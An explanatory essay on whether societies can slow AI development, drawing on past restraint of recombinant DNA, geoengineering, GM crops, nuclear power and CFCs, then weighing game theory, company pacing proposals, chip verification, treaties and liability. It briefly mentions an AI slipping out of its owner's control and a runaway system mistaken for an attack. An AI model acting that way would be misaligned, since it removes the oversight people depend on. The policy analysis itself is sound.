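Research on recombinant DNA, which involves joining genes from different organisms, is a rare case in which scientists stopped their own work. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, they complied. About seven months later, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments.

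The public became involved later. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier gene experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings, and the city council suspended such work for seven months while a board of local residents examined it. In February 1977 the city let the research go ahead under slightly stricter rules than the federal government's. Many biotechnology companies later came to Cambridge, so the rules evidently did not deter them.

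Almost nobody was selling anything made with recombinant DNA in 1974, so the pause caused little financial loss. Most American researchers also depended on federal grants, which gave officials an easy way to enforce the rules that followed.

Solar geoengineering is at a similarly early stage. It would cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, but opponents fear that it would have side effects on the climate and weaken efforts to cut emissions. In 2011 the British project SPICE planned a test that would pump water up a hose to a balloon. It postponed the test as campaigners were organising against it and cancelled it the following year. Its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent, so protest may have played only a small part.

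Protest probably mattered more to SCoPEx, a Harvard project that planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that Harvard stop. About a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. The flight posed almost no danger, but opponents objected to where the research might lead, much as many critics of AI object more to future systems than to present ones.

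Universities may be easier to stop than companies. Make Sunsets, a small American firm, has released tiny amounts of sulphur from balloons to sell credits for cooling the planet.

### What made restraint easier

| Technology | Who drove it | Feared harm | Who mobilised | Substitute | What stopped, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops in Europe | Seed companies | Unsafe food, damage to nature | Environmental groups, shoppers | Conventional crops | Approvals for about five years; farmers still grow very little |
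| Nuclear power | Governments, utilities | Accidents, waste | Residents, environmental groups, Green parties | Mainly fossil fuels | New plants in several countries, often for decades |
| CFCs | Chemical companies | Ozone loss, skin cancer | Scientists, environmental groups, consumers | Easy for sprays, slower for refrigerators | Nearly all uses, so far permanently |
| Recombinant DNA | University scientists | New diseases | Scientists, then Cambridge residents | Safer experiments | Some experiments, for about seven months each time |
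| Solar geoengineering | University scientists | Climate side effects | Environmental and Indigenous groups | Cutting emissions | Two experiments, permanently |

In the three commercial cases, people could get much the same benefit in another way. Some businesses also stood to gain from restraint. Fossil-fuel companies sold more when utilities built fewer reactors, and DuPont hoped to profit from selling replacements for CFCs. AI campaigners have no equally rich ally that would benefit if development stopped, although a company that had fallen behind might welcome limits on its leading competitors.

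Opponents also had an advantage when a product needed legal permission before it could be used. European governments could keep out GM crops by doing nothing, but most governments have to pass a law to stop an AI company from releasing a model. The American data on policy change suggest that laws are hard to pass even when most people want them.

### How much did protest contribute?

In 2023 Harrison tried to put numbers on the influence of protest, using a simple definition:

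Influence = chance of the outcome with protests − chance of the outcome without them

| Outcome | Estimated influence, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| Europe's GM moratorium | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards arms control | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| National CFC bans in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
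| Nuclear arms treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international CFC rules, 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison thinks protest raised SCoPEx's chance of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points. In Kazakhstan, which inherited nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union, protesters helped to close a huge nuclear test site, but Harrison gives more credit for the country's disarmament to American diplomacy and money.

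These are one person's judgements. Harrison spent between two and five hours on most cases and acknowledges his uncertainty. He knows most about GM crops, which he researched for 70 to 80 hours, and he also surveyed six historians. He calls the ranges confidence intervals but did not calculate them from data. He first treated each outcome as certain once the protests had happened, but changed his definition when a reader pointed out that this exaggerated the protests' influence. He discloses that he has taken part in protests against AI.

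The ranking of the cases is more believable than the numbers. Harrison generally gives protest more credit for national policies and one university experiment than for international agreements. Such agreements, which would include an AI treaty, depend on governments that the protesters cannot vote out.

### Do we remember only the successes?

Harrison looked for cases in which protest might have worked, so his list cannot show how often protest works. Suppose that 10 out of 100 campaigns against technologies succeeded, and that historians wrote about all 10 successes but only 5 of the failures. Their readers would think the success rate was two-thirds instead of one in ten. Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of such campaigns, so the real rate is unknown.

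Hindsight can also hide the successes of public pressure, because people may later assume that a technology dropped early would never have worked. The US Senate cut funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971 after more than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups lobbied against it. The project also had soaring costs and serious technical problems, so it is hard to say whether it would have survived without the opposition.

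Comparing campaigns against the same technology in different places partly corrects for a focus on successful campaigns, because it includes some that failed. Opponents of GM crops won in Europe and lost in the United States. Opponents of nuclear power had far more success in Germany than in France. These comparisons suggest that political institutions matter a great deal, since the technology was much the same in each place.

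### Can anyone hold back a general-purpose technology?

AI may be harder to restrain than any of these, because it resembles electricity or the printing press, which people found uses for across the economy. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that such general-purpose technologies almost always spread. The Ottoman Empire, by his account, had no printing press until 1727, and Japan's rulers shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually adopted what they had resisted.

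Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make a sharper version of the argument. They say a technology is easy to restrain when people can replace it cheaply, as they replaced nuclear power with coal and gas. The real test is a technology that gives its owner a large, quick advantage that nothing else can provide. They point out that Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the nineteenth century, and that American limits on strong encryption collapsed in the 1990s. They accept that human cloning looks like an exception, but argue that it would take decades to bring anyone an advantage. (Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all jobs, so they have an interest in the conclusion.)

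None of the five civilian cases passes the test. Europe gave up genetically modified soybeans when it could buy ordinary ones, and the cancelled experiments had no customers. So these cases are poor evidence that societies could permanently give up very powerful AI.

These cases are better evidence that societies can delay or shape a technology than that they can stop it. Barnett and colleagues allow that delay and regulation may be possible. Harrison argues that the failures Suleyman cites were often very long delays, and that even a few years might matter a great deal if researchers used them to make AI safer. He also thinks electricity is the wrong comparison, because many earlier general-purpose technologies came from scattered inventors, while a handful of very large companies build the most advanced AI. That makes AI easier to regulate for now, though less so if cheaper computing lets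 more developers catch up.

Whether AI has a substitute depends on what campaigners want to stop. AI as a whole has no obvious substitute, but a ban on superintelligence would leave people with the AI they already use and with more specialised systems. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that technology does not follow a fixed path and that societies can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. Barnett and colleagues would reply that systems able to replace workers entirely will outcompete those that only help them. If they are right, the gap between permitted and banned AI would widen every year, and the temptation to break the ban would grow.

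### When restraint does harm

Critics of these movements say some of them succeeded for bad reasons. They argue that utilities burned more fossil fuel when they built fewer nuclear reactors, and that the resulting air pollution killed people. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in reactor building after Chernobyl has cost 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. They warn against taking the figure literally. It leaves out accidents the missing reactors might have had, and it assumes that Chernobyl caused the slowdown, which is doubtful for the United States. They also found that many countries kept older reactors running past their planned retirement, and that such reactors had more accidents.

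The evidence from Germany rests on fewer assumptions because it concerns nuclear plants that actually closed. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, cited by Makarin and colleagues, estimated that the closures after Fukushima cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, largely because Germany burned more fossil fuel.

Most scientists consider approved GM crops as safe to eat as conventional ones. Avoiding them probably did little harm in Europe, where food was plentiful, but may have done more in poorer countries. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused American food aid that contained GM maize. According to UNCTAD, the United States told the WTO panel that Europe's moratorium had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict GM trade and research. The EU answered that it was defending every country's right to assess the risks. The Zambian government had its own health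 worries, so Europe's share of the blame for the refusal is hard to establish.

These cases suggest that public pressure can succeed whether or not the fear behind it is well founded. Supporters of a safer course for AI often reply that it is better to err on the side of caution, because extinction, unlike a restriction, cannot be reversed. This argument is strong if the danger is real and reasonably likely. But opponents of nuclear power also thought they were preventing a catastrophe, and lifting a restriction can take decades. Technology companies are now backing a revival of American nuclear power to supply their data centres, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that public opposition could still obstruct it.

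## What would it take for society to choose a safer course?

By the end of November 2026, most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly proposed limits on their own industry. Yet no law limited how fast the companies could develop AI. People can agree on what they want and still not get it, because what each of them should do depends on what the others will do. A company that slows down alone may simply lose its customers to a rival, and a politician who speaks out alone may lose donors and gain nothing.

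### The assurance problem

Game theorists call this an assurance problem if each party would hold back once it was confident that the others would too. Suppose two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. The table shows what a developer gains from each choice (the numbers are invented):

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

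Both developers do best if both hold back. But one that holds back alone gets nothing, so a nervous developer will race. If *p* is the chance that the other holds back, the average gains are:

Hold back: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

Race: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

A developer does better by holding back only if 4p is more than 2 + p, so p, the probability that its rival also holds back, must exceed 2/3. A developer that is 60% sure its rival will hold back will race, even though it would prefer that neither raced.

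Suppose a law imposes a penalty of 1.5 on racing. The average gain from racing falls to 0.5 + p, and holding back becomes the better choice once p exceeds 1/6. The law works partly by making each developer less afraid of the other, so it can change behaviour even if the penalty is smaller than the prize.

The result changes if the lone racer gains 5 instead of 3. Racing then brings 2 + 3p on average, and holding back would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Racing is therefore always the better choice for each developer, however much they trust each other. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers race and get 2 each when they could have had 4 each.

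| Gain from racing alone | Chance needed without a penalty | Chance needed with a penalty of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2/3 | More than 1/6 |
| 5 | Holding back never pays | More than 1/2 |

The first version is closer to how AI company leaders describe their own position, since they say they would slow down if their rivals did, but it may be too kind to them. The second version would fit better if the first company to build superintelligence could take over most of the market. In both versions, a government can penalize companies within its own country, and in this example a penalty above 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

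States fit the second version better, at least while their leaders believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. No world government can fine the United States or China. But the gain from racing alone depends partly on what leaders believe. A leader who thinks the winner would probably lose control of its own AI has no reason to value winning at 5, and if the value falls below 4, the problem is again one of assurance. Persuading leaders of the danger could therefore help more than promises between states.

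Real races also have more than two competitors. Suppose a company has four serious rivals and is 90% sure that each will hold back. If their choices are independent, the chance that all four hold back is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just short of the two-thirds it needs. Voluntary restraint gets harder with every new competitor, but a law that covers all of them avoids the problem.

### What the companies offered

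In either version, a developer gains when its rival holds back, whatever it does itself. So a company that intends to race has the same reason to call for a general slowdown as one that would honour it. Rivals therefore learn little from a promise to slow down unless the company has to give something up to make it.

By this standard, the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September is an easy promise to make. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

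Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay argues that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace, and that the United States try to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

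On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but announced that Anthropic was slowing down a little on its own. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and protect it better against theft. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical employees would move to safety projects. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law that initially sets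 this waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the model to estimate how much time each measure would buy. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used it to estimate the delay to superintelligence:

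| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research 2 weeks later, nearly all white-collar work 4 weeks later | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The six-week delay has so little effect because the company's other research continues. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new AI model. Gould and Bostock explain that even then, researchers carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree, but they are not independent, since both come from the same model. Lifland thinks that model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, and he stresses how uncertain the waiting-period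 figures are.

Two or three days is also not a full measure of what Anthropic did. If the six weeks produce a model that is harder to steal and behaves more reliably, they are useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. As a signal to rivals the delay is harder to judge. Amodei's company accepted a real handicap, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But investors do not seem to have minded. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. (Shares also move for other reasons, and Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks.)

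### Where to set a limit, and how to measure it

OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that people can stay in control only if there are limits on how far superintelligence outstrips them. AI developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) presents this as a request for AI companies to agree on the limits. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. The education technologist Stephen Downes, in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there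 are no limits.

Whether it amounts to more depends largely on the measure. A week earlier, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) had reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

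Loss is useful because it keeps falling steadily after models have passed most ordinary tests. But it doesn't measure what models gain from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches them to do things like solve scientific problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same loss, so a limit based only on loss would have treated them alike, but they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

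Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he also argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A badly chosen limit could make AI riskier. According to Lorica, one of Anthropic's concerns is that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

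Companies can also reach a fixed limit sooner than expected. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Suppose the companies had set the first limit 0.05 below the current level. OpenAI would have taken more than two years to reach it at the old rate, but would take about four months at the new one, and regulators would have only that long to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI measured its loss on its own private computer code, so outsiders could not check the figures without access to the company.

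Companies may also need government help to agree on limits, because competition law in most countries restricts deals between rivals to hold back a product. Pachocki proposed that each company adopt the common limits individually, which may reduce the legal risk but gives each company little assurance that the others will follow them.

### People who agree without knowing it

Campaigners hope that many people in politics and the AI industry are privately more worried than they admit. If they are, a few public statements could change a great deal.

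The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that two groups with almost the same preferences can behave very differently. In his example, each person in a crowd of 100 will join a riot once a certain number of others have. One person's threshold is 0, the next person's is 1, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, which is enough for the second, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person riots alone, because nobody is willing to be the second to join. An opinion poll could hardly detect the difference between the two crowds.

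People also hide what they want, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In East Germany before 1989, many people who disliked the regime publicly supported it because open opponents could lose their jobs or freedom. Each of them saw only everyone else's apparent loyalty. Once some people protested and went unpunished, others found it safer to join, and the regime fell within months, to almost everyone's surprise.

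A public statement does more than a private conversation because it creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. Ten legislators may each be worried about AI and suspect that some of the others are too, but none of them can be sure of support. If all ten sign the same public letter, each can act without fear of being the only one, even if the letter didn't change anyone's opinion.

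Some events in AI politics fit this pattern, such as the burst of cross-party activity in Congress after AI company employees spoke out in September. ControlAI's growing list of British signatories may be another case, but the group briefed politicians one by one, so some of them probably changed their minds rather than revealing views they already held.

Survey evidence, however, suggests that the general public has little hidden agreement for a campaign to expose. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, Americans overestimated how many others took the near-term risk of extinction seriously. Hidden agreement is more likely among people with something to lose by speaking, such as employees who hold shares in AI companies, or Republican legislators whose president calls the danger a hoax.

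Preference falsification can also help campaigners while misleading them about how much support they have. Once worrying about AI becomes respectable, sceptics may keep quiet or sign statements they do not believe, and a coalition that relies on them could collapse as suddenly as it formed. Thresholds and hidden opinions are hard to measure beforehand, so these theories explain sudden changes much better than they predict them.

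### What has to be in place

Advocates stress different conditions for a binding choice, but five come up repeatedly: voters who care enough to reward or punish politicians, a drafted law, support from both parties, a way to verify that developers comply, and an agreement that includes China. By December 2026, drafting had advanced the most, with several bills in the US Congress and one in the British Parliament. Voters still ranked AI low among their priorities, and the American parties were starting to diverge on regulation.

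Verification matters to the assurance problem because a penalty deters only those who expect to be caught. If inspectors catch half of all violators, a penalty of 1.5 has an expected value of only 0.75. In the first version of the example, holding back is then the better choice only if the chance that the rival also holds back exceeds 5/12, compared with 1/6 when every violator is caught.

Most plans for verification rely on counting chips, because training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of chips, which few companies can make. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full account of the training run, and inspectors would check the chips' records against it. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could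 secretly assemble enough chips to train a large model. This system would detect a huge hidden training run more easily than one that used a new method needing fewer chips. If the chips had to be redesigned, the system would take years to prepare.

China and the United States have taken a small first step. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly,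 Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. An incident channel could keep either country from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack, but it does not require them to hold back.

The longer a slowdown has to last, the more a deal with China matters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A waiting period that delayed superintelligence by about four months would use up only part of that lead. But in September Amodei had spoken of gaining "an extra year or two", which would take more than the whole lead unless China slowed down too. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which makes an international agreement close to essential. On that view, the United States should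 pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

### Four routes to a binding choice

**National law.** Amodei wants a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace frontier development. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, and even its training or use inside the company. States could mostly go further than the federal rules. Lifland supports the first three elements but would limit the computing power companies use for AI research, rather than block models that reach a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. Nobody yet knows how to measure a model's danger reliably, so any official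 who blocked one would have to make a contested judgement. A limit on computing power would be easier to apply but would also slow harmless research.

**A treaty.** Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in 2025 under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs. Of these routes, only a treaty directly binds foreign developers, but it may be too slow. The talks that led to the 1963 test ban began in 1958, and the INF Treaty came six years after Reagan's first offer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers entirely in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also describes political institutions as very slow. Governments can move faster when their leaders want an agreement,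 as in the final talks on the test ban, which took less than two weeks.

**Liability.** Courts can already make companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness, and legislators could make such cases easier to win. But a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose, for illustration, that a company worth $500 billion takes a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $0.5 billion, and it would pay nothing if the accident killed everyone. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse, so that companies would pay for some of the larger risk before a catastrophe happens. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as arguing that companies should stay liable even when they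 obey safety rules, and that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz agrees with both points, though he thinks Anthropic's own standards are "woefully inadequate".

A government can convene a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear experts from all sides and recommend what to do. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, a question that party leaders had avoided for decades, and in 2018 voters agreed by about two to one. An assembly on AI would have to weigh drawbacks of a safer course that people answering a poll can ignore, such as slower medical research. But governments can disregard an assembly's recommendations. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention unfiltered, but his government weakened or dropped many of the 149 it produced in 2020.

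The routes can support one another. A national law that requires evaluators inside AI companies would also give a country something to show treaty inspectors, and a lawsuit can uncover documents that legislators need. A lawsuit or an assembly could start quickly, but only a law or treaty could impose a general limit.

### The case against slowing down

A slowdown could have serious downsides, though its supporters often treat it as a precaution with none. Some of the best descriptions of these downsides come from people who now want to slow down. Amodei, for example, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

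A rough calculation shows what this argument turns on. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, and that a slowdown postpones this by one year. It would cost 20 million lives. The world has about 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than:

20 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.25 percentage points

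That may seem a low bar to someone who puts the risk at 10%, and an impossible one to someone who puts it at 0.1%. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for delay, and lost economic growth, which would weaken it. It also assumes that the year would reduce the risk. If a pause merely postponed the same careless decisions, it would lead to the 20 million deaths without saving anyone. Limits on superintelligence would lead to fewer deaths if more specialised AI could deliver many of the cures, as some campaigners argue it could.

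Careful developers may also be overtaken by careless ones. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he supports export controls to keep China behind. The same worry applies to companies. If only the most safety-minded firm slows down, the next firm's safety standards start to matter more than its own. This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against a law that covers every American developer, as long as the delay doesn't exceed the country's lead.

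A pause on pretraining might also be followed by a jump in AI abilities, which would leave safety researchers less time to study each step. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that companies could spend the pause finding better ways to train models. Limits on AI research itself could address this, but they are harder to enforce than a cap on large training runs.

Limits on AI could also concentrate power. Strict rules favour companies that can afford to comply, and a government that decides who may train advanced AI could keep the best systems for itself. A worldwide limit would also require someone to monitor who owns large numbers of chips. OpenAI argues that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would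 create the fragility that supporters of this approach fear, because a single failure or takeover would do so much damage. But leaving the industry alone could also concentrate power, because a race can end with one company or government far ahead of everyone else.

The experts may be wrong about the risk. AI researchers disagree enormously about the chance of extinction, and they have no record of past extinctions from which to calculate it. Narayanan and Kapoor think society will adopt AI slowly, even if its abilities grow fast, and will have time to correct mistakes. Rapid progress in 2026 does not refute them, since a model can perform very well in a laboratory long before hospitals or armies rely on it. Their argument is less reassuring about systems that act inside an AI company, where adoption takes days.

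Forecasters have been wrong about timing. In August 2026 the member of the AI Futures Project who expected the fastest progress gave even odds that AI would be able to replace human AI researchers before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought this was likely to happen in 2027, mainly because of new evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A forecast that changes this much in three months deserves some suspicion, but the change was towards an earlier and more dangerous date, and the next correction could go either way.

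Uncertainty therefore does not settle whether to slow down, but it makes some measures attractive to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help people find out how dangerous AI is, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Lifland, who wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, also supports making companies disclose serious incidents, so the two sides could support the same disclosure law and still disagree about what should follow it.
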